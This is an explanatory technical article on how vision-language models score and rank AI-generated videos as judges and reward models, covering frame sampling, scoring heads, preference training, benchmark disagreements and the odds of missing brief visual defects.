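# Vision-language models as judges and reward models for generated video: how they work and how they fail

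## What a video judge is and what its scores are used for

A video judge is a vision-language model (VLM) used to score, compare or criticise videos made by text-to-video generators. VLMs take images or video frames together with text and output text; many papers call them multimodal large language models. A program sends the judge a clip and a question and converts the answer into a number, usually without a person watching the clip. Developers use these numbers to compare generators, select good clips and train new generators. A judge whose scores are used to train another model, or to select among its outputs, is a reward model.

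### From prompt to clip to judge

A text-to-video generator takes a written description, the prompt, and returns a short clip. Most current systems start from random noise and remove it step by step until a coherent sequence of frames remains. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 29,348 clips from more than 20 generators for *FIRM-Video*. The median clip lasts 3.3 seconds, frame rates range from 8 to 30 frames per second (fps), and the median prompt has 27 words. Many generators also accept an image to use as the first frame. *AxE* (2026) tests Kling 4.0, Seedance 2.5 and Wan 3.0 with this kind of input.

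Before a VLM processes a clip, software picks some of the frames, usually at a fixed interval, and shrinks them. The model cuts each frame into small square patches and turns each patch, or each small group of neighbouring patches, into a token, which is a list of numbers in the same format the model uses for pieces of words. The model then processes the tokens from the frames and the question as one sequence and writes its answer.

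With patches 14 pixels on a side, a common size, a frame of 448 × 448 pixels gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches. A five-second clip at 24 fps has 120 frames, which would give 122,880 patches, so judges get only a few of the frames. VideoReward, the reward model from *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), gets two frames per second at roughly that resolution. The *FIRM-Video* judge gets eight frames per clip, however long the clip is. The number of frames per second that reach the judge is called the sampling rate, which is different from the frame rate of the video itself. At a sampling rate of 2 fps, the judge gets 10 of the five-second clip's 120 frames.

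### Three uses of a score

The oldest use of a judge's scores is to rank video generators. A benchmark runs several generators on the same prompts and ranks them by the judge's average score. This works rather well. *Rethinking Video Generation Model for the Embodied World* (2026) compares its automatic benchmark scores with human scores for ten generators on robot tasks and finds a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 would mean the same order.

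Scores also select clips. A filter drops every clip below some threshold, for instance before the clips become training data. Best-of-N sampling makes N clips for one prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. With N = 8, the *FIRM-Video* judge raised the small generator Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B from 80.40 to 82.36 on VBench, a standard benchmark, compared with picking at random. (VBench is itself automatic, so this is one machine score improving another.)

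Filtering is harder for a judge than best-of-N selection, because a threshold works only if scores reflect absolute quality. *VibeVideoBench* (Diao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared scores from three panels of VLM judges with blind human choices between pairs of videos that AI agents had made by writing code. When annotators called both videos in a pair bad, the panels still gave an average of 3.81 out of 5, the same as on other pairs, so a threshold on that score would do little to keep bad videos out.

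The third use is training. The generator produces clips, the judge scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the generator's weights to make high-scoring clips more likely. Liu and colleagues do this with VideoReward, and *VideoGen-Agent* (2026) uses a VLM's verdicts as the reward for an agent that makes videos.

A judge's errors do more harm in training than in ranking. The averaged panels in *VibeVideoBench* ranked nine systems almost exactly as people did (correlation 0.98), but agreed with people on only 73% of single pairs, and on 63% when the two scores were within 0.2 of each other. Averaging over many prompts explains most of the difference. Suppose one generator makes the better clip on 70% of prompts, and a judge picks the better clip 73% of the time, with its mistakes scattered at random. The judge then picks the better generator's clip on about 59% of prompts. Over 239 prompts, the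 number in *VibeVideoBench*, the better generator comes out ahead more than 99 times in 100. Training uses the verdicts one by one, and about a quarter of them favor the worse clip.

Random mistakes also partly cancel over a long training run, so they do less harm than mistakes that repeat, which do not cancel. If a judge never detects extra fingers, a ranking suffers little as long as all the generators draw them about equally often. But a generator trained on that judge's scores is never penalized for extra fingers, and if clips with them happen to score well for some other reason, it learns to make more. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a generator improves only in the properties its reward model detects. The extreme case is reward hacking, where the score rises while quality stays the same or falls. Diao and colleagues conclude that rewards for single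 videos should not be trusted without wide score margins, agreement among several panels or human checks. Their videos come from code and not from text-to-video generators, so the exact percentages may not carry over, but the arithmetic of averaging does.

### Why VLMs took over the job

Human ratings remain the reference, but they are slow and expensive to collect. Liu and colleagues hired professional annotators to make 182,000 comparisons, each on three criteria. For *VideoScore2*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained 15 annotators to rate 27,168 videos. Ratings also become outdated as generators change, so ratings of clips from 2023 are of little use for learning what viewers dislike in a newer generator's output. Reinforcement learning also needs scores for clips moments after they are generated, which is sooner than any annotation team can supply them.

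The older automatic measures are fast but crude. Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) compares the statistics of a whole set of generated videos with those of a set of real ones, so it cannot identify which clips are bad. CLIP similarity measures how close an image and a text lie in a model trained to match the two, so a six-fingered hand pouring water still matches "a hand pours water" well. Zhang and colleagues write in *FIRM-Video* that CLIP scores and FID, the image counterpart of FVD, often agree poorly with human judgments. A VLM can answer a plain-language question about a single clip and name a defect and when it occurs, though it may get either wrong.

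### Errors and how to count them

An artifact is a visible defect in a generated video. *Thinking with Frames* (Wang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) sorts structural artifacts into eight kinds, including extra limbs, deformed faces and solid objects that pass through each other. Artifacts are common. In *Physion-Eval* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026), experts found at least one physical glitch in 83.3% of third-person clips from Sora 2, Veo 3.1 and three other generators, with an average of about 1.3 per clip. The prompts all involved clear physical action, which is hard for generators, so everyday clips may have fewer glitches.

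A hallucination is a judge's report of an object, event or defect that the video does not contain. (Some papers use the word for the generator's errors instead.) In one *Physion-Eval* clip, melting ice sprays water for no reason and then grows; Gemini 3.1 Pro missed both errors and reported a faulty shadow that was not there. Judges can also hallucinate defects in real footage. In *Evaluating Newtonian Mechanics in Video Generative Models with Real Physical Systems* (2025), a VLM judge reported a broken physical rule in every clip of real bouncing balls.

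Recall is the share of real defects that the judge flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are real defects. If 100 frames have a defect and the judge flags 60 frames, 50 of them correctly, its recall is 50% and its precision is 83%. Wang and colleagues gave general-purpose VLMs single frames and asked whether each was distorted. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a recall of 51% and a precision of 90%, while the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a recall of 9% and a precision of 96%.

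Those precision figures are high partly because most of the test frames had a distortion. Gemini 2.5 Pro also flagged 28.5% of the normal frames, and the three numbers are consistent only if about five in six test frames were distorted. Flagging frames at random would give a precision of about 84% on such a set. Precision on a test set with so many defects is therefore a poor guide to how a judge treats clean video.

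Youden's J is the rate at which a judge calls real videos realistic minus the rate at which it calls defective generated ones realistic, so it does not depend on the mix of the two. A judge that passes 90 of 100 real clips and 70 of 100 defective ones has J = 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. A judge that passes every clip or rejects every clip has J = 0. In *Physion-Eval*, Zhang and colleagues showed clips of four to eight seconds to untrained viewers. Depending on the generator, the viewers reached a J of 0.25 to 0.37 on third-person video and 0.48 to 0.62 on first-person video. The best VLM judges reached 0.19 on third-person and 0.10 on first-person video. The VLMs failed mostly by calling nearly all the defective clips realistic.

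Many tests measure only preference, not defects. Pointwise scoring gives one video a number, while pairwise scoring picks the better of two videos. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs on which the judge and people agree, and it can be computed with or without ties. Suppose people compare 100 pairs, prefer one video in 80 of them and call the other 20 ties. A judge that picks the preferred video in 60 of the 80 has an accuracy without ties of 75%. If it also calls a tie on 5 of the 20, its accuracy with ties is 65%. VideoReward scores 73.6% without ties and 61.3% with them on its developers' own benchmark, where guessing scores 50.3% and 41.9%. Judges that output decimals almost never give two videos exactly the same score, so researchers count scores within a set margin as ties. He and colleagues count two scores as tied when they differ by no more than 5% of the scale.

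How a benchmark counts ties can change the ranking of judges. Li and colleagues count a judge's tie as a mistake. Under that rule, the reward model LiFT scores 19.5%, which looks far worse than random guessing. But LiFT calls a tie on 61% of the pairs, and on the rest it is right half the time, the same as guessing. VisionReward ranks seventh of nine reward models with 58.0%, but on the pairs it decides, it is right about 73% of the time, level with the leader.

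People also disagree with each other on close pairs, so a judge should not be measured against 100% agreement. *VBVR-Pro* (2026) reports a ceiling for human agreement of 0.77 on its videos, compared with 0.54 for GPT-5.5 as the judge and 0.52 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *VGI-Bench* (2026) reports 73.2% for a judge built on Gemini 3 Flash, and agreement in *VideoGen-Agent* ranges from 72% to 100% depending on the type of task. Comparing these numbers does not show that one judge is better than another, because they depend heavily on how close the pairs are and how ties are handled.

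### A hand with six fingers

A five-second clip at 24 fps might show a hand pouring water into a glass, with a sixth finger on the hand in three of the 120 frames (an eighth of a second). A viewer might well notice the extra finger, but a video judge can miss it at several stages of processing.

The software first samples the video at 2 fps, so the judge gets one frame in twelve and misses all three bad frames about three times in four. If a bad frame is sampled, the software then shrinks it. At the resolution VideoReward uses, a 1280 × 720 frame becomes about 600 × 336, and a finger 20 pixels wide becomes about 9 pixels wide, narrower than a single 14-pixel patch.

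Even if the sixth finger is still clearly visible in the shrunken frame, the judge may miss it, just as Gemini 2.5 Pro missed the distortion in about half of the distorted frames it received one at a time. If the question is only whether the clip matches the prompt, the correct answer is yes despite the extra finger. The judge may also lower the score because it mistakenly identifies a flickering shadow as the problem, and anyone who reads only the score will think it caught the error in the hand.

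A defect that the judge correctly notices may still not affect the result of a comparison. Suppose a clip shows a hand with the wrong number of fingers. The judge writes that the hand briefly looks odd and takes half a point off visual quality, one of three criteria scored from 0 to 5. The average of the three scores falls by 0.17. If differences of up to 5% of the scale, or 0.25 points, count as ties, the clip still ties with an otherwise identical one in which the hand has five fingers.

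In most of these cases the clip keeps a high score, and if the score is a training reward, the generator's weights shift towards whatever produced the clip, including the sixth finger. The remedy depends on the cause. Sampling frames more densely helps when the finger appeared only between sampled frames, but not when the judge overlooked it in a frame it was given.

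## How a VLM's answer becomes a reward

A VLM outputs text, but ranking, filtering and training require a number. For each token in its input, the model computes a hidden state, a list of a few thousand numbers that encodes the token and what came before it. A final layer turns the last hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks one token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. A developer can take the score from the finished text, the token probabilities or the hidden state. This choice affects how fine-grained the scores are, how much compute they take and how the judge must be trained.

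### Prompting for a score

The simplest method uses a VLM with no training on video ratings. The input is the video's frames, its text prompt and an instruction such as "rate the visual quality from 1 to 5", and the output is text containing a number. This method needs no human ratings, and a developer can switch to a better VLM as soon as one comes out.

The main weakness is that the scores tend to bunch together. *RewardVerse* (Tang, Li et al., 2026) had the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B score 240 generated videos from 1 to 5, with decimals allowed. The model's scores averaged 4.75, with a standard deviation of only 0.20, while human raters averaged about 3.65. The model gave both videos the same score in 182 of 240 pairs, and a generator in training can't learn anything from a tie.

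Most of these ties disappear if the program replaces the written score with an average of the scores 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the model gives each score's token. If the model gives "3" a probability of 10%, "4" 50% and "5" 40%, the weighted average is 4.3. With this method, Tang and colleagues got one tie instead of 182. Accuracy on the pairs with different scores fell from 93% to 80%, but the 93% covers only 58 pairs. Out of all 240 pairs, the written scores put 54 in the right order, and the weighted averages put about 190 in the right order. The weighted averages were still close together, with an average gap of 0.17 points within a pair.

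On a larger test set, Gemini 3.1 Pro's written scores were widely spread rather than bunched together (standard deviation 1.5), and averaged 0.4 points below the human raters' scores. Their correlation with the human scores was still only 0.49.

A prompted VLM can still outperform most trained reward models. Li and colleagues used weighted averages to score clips with GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model from 2025. It picked the better clip in 70.1% of pairs, ranking second among eleven judges, nine of which were trained reward models. VideoReward ranked first, with 73.3%. Stronger VLMs have come out since, so the advantage of special training may be smaller now.

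### Regression heads and special tokens

A developer can also skip the text answer and replace the VLM's final layer with a regression head. The head is often a single linear layer, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results. The input is the video and the prompt, and the output is a decimal number for each quality the head scores. The head usually uses the hidden state of the last token, because only that position can draw on the entire input. This is fast because the model runs only once, and the decimal scores rarely tie. VideoScore, a reward model from 2024, works this way.

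A new head has to be trained to judge quality from scratch, so it needs many human ratings, and it gives no reasons for its scores. *Think, then Score* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that such models are also prone to shortcuts. A preference label records which clip people liked better, but not why. If the best generator in the training data also happens to produce warm colors, the head may learn to give warm colors higher scores.

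Liu and colleagues describe another problem, which they call context leakage. When a single token holds all the information used for scoring, the same video can get a different visual-quality score depending on the prompt it's paired with, even though the prompt is irrelevant to how sharp the picture is.

VideoReward adds one special token to the VLM's input for each quality dimension. The language part of a VLM processes its input from left to right, so a token's hidden state cannot depend on anything that comes after it. The tokens for visual quality and motion quality come after the video but before the prompt, so the prompt cannot affect them. The token for text alignment comes after the prompt. One shared linear layer turns each token's hidden state into a score.

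This makes the scores more consistent but hardly more accurate. On VideoGen-RewardBench, the developers' own benchmark, accuracy without ties rose from 73.4% to 73.6% overall and from 72.4% to 74.7% on motion, but fell slightly on visual quality. Special tokens also fix the list of dimensions in advance, so a developer who wants a separate score for physical plausibility has to collect new ratings and retrain the model.

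### The probability of "yes"

A fourth method is to ask the VLM a yes-or-no question, such as whether the video matches the prompt, and use the probability of "yes" as the score. This keeps the VLM's original final layer, so training can build on the model's existing ability to answer questions. (VisionReward adds up weighted answers to 64 such questions.) But training on yes-or-no answers pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1, so a decent clip and an excellent one may both score close to 1.

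*SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) compared three of these methods, and its own head that combines hidden states from several layers, on VLMs from the InternVL3 family. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the judge scored the better video higher. "Familiar" videos come from the same in-house collection as the training data, and "new" ones come from other generators, including Veo 3 and Wan 2.2.

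| Source of the score | Physics and deformity, familiar | Physics and deformity, new | Text alignment, familiar | Text alignment, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 74.7 | 78.7 | 72.4 | 31.9 |
| Probability of "yes" | 75.4 | 78.5 | 71.6 | 31.4 |
| Special token | 75.9 | 73.6 | 76.3 | 58.4 |
| Several layers | 78.5 | 80.1 | 79.0 | 60.3 |

The two results near 31% are worse than chance because the scores took only a few values, so many pairs tied, and a tie counts as a miss. Apart from those two results, the differences are mostly small, and the special token does worst on defects in new videos. The best-performing head is the developers' own, so an independent comparison might favor it less.

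Accuracy depends only on which clip scores higher, but many training algorithms also use the size of the gap between scores. Lian and colleagues added a penalty that trains the reward model to sort clips into pass and fail. Its accuracy stayed at about 78%, but the average gap between the scores of good and bad clips shrank from 3.72 to 2.97, and a generator trained on those scores was worse.

### Reasoning before the score

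In the fifth method, the VLM writes an analysis and then a score. Everything the model writes becomes part of its input, so if the analysis mentions a sixth finger, the model can take that into account when it writes the score. People can also read the analysis and check it against the video.

Writing an analysis before the score is slower, since the model has to generate hundreds of tokens for every clip. Written scores also bring back the problem of ties. And training is harder because it usually relies on reinforcement learning, which gives one reward to the entire answer. If a good analysis ends in a wrong score, training makes the good analysis less likely too.

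Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning makes scores more accurate. *Think, then Score*, which introduced the DeScore reward model, found that judges that reason first agreed with human preferences more often than regression heads did. He and colleagues trained a judge with and without written rationales. The rationales raised the share of scores that exactly matched the human ones from 32.2% to 39.8%, but they lowered accuracy at picking the better of two videos from 54.7% to 50.8% on VideoGen-RewardBench and from 58.6% to 52.4% on a second set of pairs. Picking the better video is usually the more relevant test for a reward model.

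DeScore combines reasoning with a regression head. The VLM writes an analysis, and the head computes a score from the hidden state of a special token placed after the analysis. In the first stage of training, the developers hide the analysis at random so that the head also has to learn from the video. They then train the analysis by reinforcement learning and the score directly on human preferences.

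### Learning from human preferences

Most recent reward models learn from pairs of clips in which people have picked the better one. The standard method is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952. It gives each clip a score *s* and turns the scores into a probability that people prefer clip A to clip B:

P(A preferred) = e^sA / (e^sA + e^sB)

If clip A scores 1 point higher than clip B, people should prefer A 73% of the time, and if it scores 3 points higher, 95% of the time. In training, the reward model scores both clips, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the clip people chose. If people chose A, the loss is 0.31 when A is ahead by 1 point and 1.31 when A is behind by 1 point. Lowering the loss raises the chosen clip's score relative to the other's, and the effect is strongest on pairs where the model scored the rejected clip much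 higher.

Only the difference between two scores matters here, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing, and a score of 2 has no meaning by itself. If both clips in a pair always come from the same prompt, as in VideoReward's data, training never directly compares scores across prompts. This is one reason a threshold that works for one prompt may fail for another. Lian and colleagues avoid this by labeling single clips as pass or fail and pairing passing clips with failing clips from different prompts.

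The alternative is to train on ratings, for instance from 1 to 5. Liu and colleagues had the same annotators rate clips and compare them, and the reward models trained on comparisons were more accurate at every training set size. On VideoGen-RewardBench, accuracy excluding ties was 72.6% with comparisons and 70.2% with ratings. Comparisons capture more detail because people may give two clips a 4 and still prefer one.

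People also call many pairs a tie, and the plain Bradley-Terry model has no place for ties. If the developers simply drop those pairs, nothing stops the reward model from giving two equally good clips very different scores, and Liu and colleagues found that this often happened. They therefore used an extended version with a third outcome and a constant θ, which is greater than 1:

P(A preferred) = e^sA / (e^sA + θ e^sB)

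P(B preferred) = e^sB / (e^sB + θ e^sA)

P(tie) = (θ² − 1) e^sA e^sB / [(e^sA + θ e^sB)(e^sB + θ e^sA)]

The three probabilities add up to 1. A larger θ makes ties more likely, and θ = 1 gives the plain model again. VideoReward uses θ = 5:

| A's lead in score | A preferred | B preferred | Tie | A preferred, plain model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 17% | 67% | 50% |
| 1 | 35% | 7% | 58% | 73% |
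| 3 | 80% | 1% | 19% | 95% |

When people call a pair of clips a tie, training pulls the two scores together, and when they prefer one clip, it pushes the scores well apart. A tie is the most likely outcome until the scores differ by about 1.5 points. With ties counted, accuracy rose from the plain model's 52.3% to 60.5% on visual quality and from 59.4% to 64.6% on motion quality. On motion, the plain model was barely better than random scores, which get 59.1%. Overall accuracy hardly changed (61.2% to 61.5%).

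The labels are noisy. Lian et al. had five annotators label the same material. The annotators' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.35 for comparisons and 0.49 for pass-or-fail labels. He et al. report 0.78 to 0.92 for scores from 1 to 5, but they measured this in trial rounds of 30 videos each. Their collection also ranges from crude early clips to nearly photorealistic ones, which probably makes agreement easier.

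### VideoReward

To build VideoReward's training data, Liu and colleagues ran 16,000 prompts through 12 generators released between June 2023 and September 2024, producing 108,000 clips of three to six seconds. Three annotators judged each pair of clips, and a reviewer settled disagreements.

Visual quality covers what a still frame can show, such as sharpness, detail, beauty and plausible anatomy. Motion quality covers stability and natural movement, and an almost motionless clip scores low on it. Text alignment covers whether the subject, action, setting, style and camera movement match the prompt. A sixth finger counts against visual quality, and one that appears and vanishes should also count against motion quality.

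The underlying VLM, Qwen2-VL-2B, is small, with about two billion parameters. It receives two frames per second, or about 6 to 12 frames from a clip of three to six seconds. The developers found that a fixed interval between frames worked better than a fixed number of frames, especially for judging motion in clips of different lengths. This makes sense, because with a fixed number of frames the same movement looks faster in a long clip than in a short one. More frames and higher resolution also generally helped. To get an overall score, the developers put the three scores on a common scale and average them.

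VideoReward had the highest average of the eleven judges that Li and colleagues tested in October 2026, even though none of its training clips come from a generator newer than September 2024.

### VideoScore2

VideoScore2 is one of the models that reason before they score. Its dataset contains clips that 22 generators produced from 2,933 prompts. Annotators scored each clip from 1 to 5 on visual quality, text alignment and physical or common-sense consistency, and added short comments such as "low resolution, brightness is unstable".

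Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the long rationales in the training data. It received some frames and the annotators' comments, but not their scores, and gave its own scores along with each analysis. When its score was within one point of the human score, the developers kept the human score. When the two differed by two points, they used the average, and when they differed by three or more, they had Claude try again. In one batch of 14,853 scores, 32% matched exactly, 52% were one point apart and 14% were two points apart. GPT-5-mini then edited the rationales to fit the final scores, for instance by changing "slight blur" to "noticeable blur".

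So the rationales only partly record what people noticed, and some of the wording was adapted to an existing score. A judge trained on them learns to write analyses that fit its scores, but those analyses may not describe the video correctly.

Training started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and had two stages. In the first, the model learned to reproduce the rationales and scores through supervised training. The second used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight answers for the same clip, and training made the answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. An answer received a reward of 1 if all three scores matched the human scores, 0.7 if one was off by a point, 0.4 if two were, 0.1 if all three were, and 0 if any score was off by two or more. Performance on the developers' own benchmark peaked after about 300 steps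 and fell with more training.

On that benchmark, VideoScore2 matched the human score exactly 44.35% of the time. The next best, an updated version of the original VideoScore, did so 38.41% of the time. VideoScore2 did best on visual quality (50.1%) and worst on physical consistency (39.1%). It was within one point of the human score 90.8% of the time, but this is a lenient measure, because a judge that always answers 3 would be within one point on every clip except those rated 1 or 5.

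VideoScore2's published formula converts its written scores into decimals by multiplying the most likely score by its probability. This mixes up how good a clip is with how sure the model is. A clip that gets a 4 with 60% probability ends up at 2.4, while a clip that gets a 3 with 90% probability ends up at 2.7, so the clip with the lower rating ranks higher. An average of all the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, would normally rank them the other way round. The decimals still raised accuracy from 30.2% to 50.6% on one set of pairs, because whole-number scores tie so often, but they made almost no difference on VideoGen-RewardBench.

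### The UnifiedReward family

*VQ-Insight* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes UnifiedReward (2025) as a single model that learns both to compare two outputs and to score one, for generated content and for answers to questions about images and video. UnifiedReward writes its scores as text. A second version, UnifiedReward-Think, reasons before it answers. UnifiedReward-2.0 and UnifiedReward-Flex came later.

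The original VideoScore ranks videos in roughly the right order, but its scores often differ from human ones. In tests by He and colleagues, it matched the human score exactly only 25% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Yet its correlation with human scores was 0.52, the highest of any model except VideoScore2. Its coarse scores hurt it in comparisons between videos. Lian and colleagues measured an accuracy of 10.6% on text alignment in clips from newer generators, counting ties as misses.

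UnifiedReward-Think did better on pairs, but not on every benchmark. In the *VQ-Insight* tests, it scored 74.4% without ties on GenAI-Bench, which has mostly older and shorter clips, but only 62.6% on MonetBench. The paper's own model, VQ-Insight, scored 76.6% and 75.6%. Part of its lead on MonetBench may come from training on comparisons that the benchmark's makers had collected.

Li and colleagues paired clips from a strong generator with clips from a smaller one. The two latest versions, UnifiedReward-2.0 and UnifiedReward-Flex, picked the stronger generator's clip 87% and 88% of the time. In three tests where the clips differed mainly in motion, their accuracy was between 48% and 57%, close to chance.

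### What a single number leaves out

Training a generator usually requires one number per clip, so VideoReward averages its three scores. Suppose one clip scores 1.2 on visual quality, 0.9 on motion and −0.6 on text alignment, and another scores 0.5 on all three. Both get a reward of 0.5, although the first matches its prompt less closely. VideoReward's developers chose the equal weights, and viewers might care far more about one dimension than another.

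The weights can matter a great deal. Liu and colleagues used reward scores to steer a generator while it was making a clip. When they put all the weight on visual and motion quality, the steered clips beat unsteered ones on visual quality 86% of the time and on motion 93% of the time, but on text alignment only 27% of the time. With all the weight on text alignment, the figures were 61%, 46% and 70%. (VideoReward was also the judge of these comparisons.)

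A single number also doesn't show where or when something went wrong. If a sixth finger appears only briefly, the low score still applies to the whole clip, and the generator needs scores from many other clips to learn what the problem was. Wang and colleagues point out in *Thinking with Frames* that existing reward models can even give high scores to clips with severe structural distortions, because good looks and smooth motion make up for them.

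The scoring scale itself may also be unstable. Tang and colleagues use the term "scalar drift" for two problems: scores bunch near the top, and the same video can get a different score when someone rewords the instruction. They reduce both by having the model write scoring criteria before it sees the video. Scoring each dimension separately also preserves more information, but some of it is lost later if the training algorithm needs the scores combined into a single number.

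### Which models lead VideoGen-RewardBench

Most of these papers use VideoGen-RewardBench, a benchmark of about 26,500 pairs of clips from 12 generators, with human preferences on the three VideoReward dimensions and on overall quality. KwaiVGI's *VideoGen-RewardBench* leaderboard dates from February 2025 and lists only five entries, one of them random guessing, so it doesn't show current standings. VideoReward ranks first on it, six points ahead of VisionReward in overall accuracy without ties.

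The 2026 papers disagree about the order:

- In May, the developers of DeScore reported 76.8% for their model and 72.2% for VideoReward, without ties. The second figure matches VideoReward's published accuracy on text alignment, not its overall accuracy, so the comparison probably covers text alignment only. That is also what DeScore's training data is about.
- In September, Tang and colleagues still had VideoReward in first place, with 72.2% on text alignment and 75.6% on visual quality. RewardVerse, their own model, came next with 62.3% and 66.0%. The original UnifiedReward got 56.4% and 39.4%.
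- In October, Li and colleagues put UnifiedReward-2.0 and UnifiedReward-Flex in the lead and VideoReward third among nine reward models.

The comparisons conflict largely because they tested different models. The September comparison used older versions of UnifiedReward, and the October one did not include DeScore or RewardVerse. The two new UnifiedReward models lead on the most recent evidence, but nobody seems to have compared them directly with DeScore.

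VideoReward also has an advantage on the benchmark, because the same team defined the dimensions and ran the annotation for both the benchmark and VideoReward's training set. Tang and colleagues treat its result as an upper bound and exclude it from the comparison. They say its training set defines the benchmark, which slightly overstates the link, since the benchmark's prompts and videos come from a separate collection.

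Papers count ties differently, which makes their numbers harder to compare. The benchmark itself uses whichever tie margin gives each judge its best result, and VideoReward gets 61.3% with ties under that rule. He and colleagues fix the margin at 5% and get 59.7% for VideoReward, 51.5% for VideoScore2 and only 16.8% for the updated VideoScore. That last result is far below random guessing, probably because most of the updated VideoScore's scores are so close together that they count as ties.

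A high rank may also be weak evidence that a reward model can detect defects. Li and colleagues found that on benchmarks of this type, a simple predictor based only on which generators made the two clips can beat most reward models. A reward model can therefore do well by recognizing the general look of a better generator. This ability is of limited use in training, where the clips usually come from the same generator.

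## Fixed-interval frame sampling and the errors it skips

A judge can penalize a defect only if it receives at least one frame showing the defect. Most judging software takes frames at a fixed interval and discards the rest.

### Why judges get only some of the frames

Judges sample frames mainly to limit the number of tokens they process. GPT-5.5 covers each image with patches of 32 × 32 pixels, and each patch counts as one token, according to OpenAI's *Images and vision*. A 1280 × 720 frame takes 40 × 23 = 920 tokens. Qwen models need 902 for the same frame, by the formula in Alibaba Cloud's *Visual understanding models*. With GPT-5.5, all 120 frames of a five-second clip take about 110,000 tokens, while the ten frames sampled at 2 fps take 9,200.

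OpenAI's model page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a price of $10 per million input tokens. If this newer model counts images the same way, judging one clip costs about $1.10 with every frame and 9 cents at 2 fps. Scoring 100,000 clips during a training run would cost about $110,000 with every frame or $9,200 at 2 fps, before any discounts.

Context limits matter less for short clips. Google's *Video understanding* lists 258 tokens per frame, or 66 at low resolution. At 258 tokens, a Gemini model with a one-million-token context can fit about 3,900 frames, or 2 minutes and 40 seconds of video at 24 fps. Every frame of a five-second clip would fit easily.

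Developers who run an open VLM on their own hardware reach a frame limit sooner. *VideoRewardBench* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 reward models that judge text answers about videos. It generally gave each open model as many frames as the model's context window and the available GPU memory allowed. InternVL3-8B got 32 frames per video, but the larger InternVL3-78B got only 8.

Neighboring frames are nearly identical, so most add little. An older code example, OpenAI's *Processing and narrating a video with GPT-4.1-mini's visual capabilities*, extracts 618 frames from a video and notes that the model can follow the video without all of them. That is reasonable for a summary, but a judge also has to catch defects that last a fraction of a second.

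### Sampling rates in use

Gemini models sample video at 1 fps unless the developer sets another rate. Google warns that this may lose detail in fast action. (Some recent Flash models can also choose frames themselves.)

Alibaba Cloud's *Text Generation and Visual Understanding* lists Qwen4-Max, Qwen3.7-Plus and Qwen3.8-Flash as current models that accept video. The default sampling rate for Qwen models is 2 fps, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Image and video understanding*, and developers can set it anywhere from 0.1 to 10 fps and cap the number of frames. If a long video would need more frames than the cap allows, the software spaces the allowed frames evenly across it, so the actual rate falls below the requested rate.

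GPT-6 Astra accepts images but not video, so it has no default frame sampling rate. Whoever uses it as a judge has to extract the frames, and two studies that use it may give it quite different input.

Some researchers sample more densely. In *Anti-Prompt*, Song, Lee and colleagues (2026) alter photos so that generators can't animate them convincingly, then check the resulting videos with a judge that receives frames sampled at 4 fps plus the first and last frames. In *KeyFrame-Compass*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) sample at 8 fps to judge videos generated from a series of reference images.

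The table shows how far apart the frames are in a short clip and in a longer video.

| Judge | Frames it gets | Gap in a 5-second clip | Gap in a 1-minute video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini models, default | 1 fps | 1 s | 1 s |
| *FIRM-Video* judge | 8 per clip | 0.63 s | 7.5 s |
| VideoReward | 2 fps | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Qwen models, default | 2 fps | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Judge in *Anti-Prompt* | 4 fps, plus first and last | 0.25 s | 0.25 s |
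| Claude 3.7 Sonnet in *VideoRewardBench* | 20 per video | 0.25 s | 3 s |
| UnifiedReward in *VideoRewardBench* | 32 per video | 0.16 s | 1.9 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in *KeyFrame-Compass* | 8 fps | 0.13 s | 0.13 s |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B in *VideoRewardBench* | 64 per video | 0.08 s | 0.94 s |

When a model samples a fixed number of frames, the gap between them grows with the length of the video. UnifiedReward's 32 frames are closer together than VideoReward's in a five-second clip, but almost four times as far apart in a one-minute video.

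### The chance of catching a brief defect

Suppose a defect lasts *d* seconds and the judge gets one frame every Δ seconds. If the sampling times are random relative to the defect, the chance that at least one sampled frame shows it is

P = min(1, d/Δ)

When frames are sampled every Δ seconds, shifting all the sampling times by Δ produces the same pattern, so the possible shifts range from 0 to Δ. If a defect lasts *d* seconds and *d* is less than Δ, a sample falls inside the defect for a share *d*/Δ of those shifts. If the defect lasts at least Δ seconds, a sample always falls inside it.

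A sixth finger that appears in 3 consecutive frames of a 24 fps video lasts 0.125 seconds. Sampling at 2 fps takes one frame every 0.5 seconds, so the chance of catching the finger is 0.125/0.5, or 25%. The table gives the chances for defects of different lengths.

| Length of the defect at 24 fps | 1 fps | 2 fps | 5 fps | 8 fps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 frame (0.042 s) | 4.2% | 8.3% | 20.8% | 33.3% |
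| 3 frames (0.125 s) | 12.5% | 25% | 62.5% | 100% |
| 12 frames (0.5 s) | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At Gemini's default rate of 1 fps, a judge would miss a three-frame defect in a 24 fps video seven times out of eight. It would need to sample at 8 fps to guarantee that it sees at least one of those three frames, and it would need every frame to guarantee that it sees a defect lasting a single frame.

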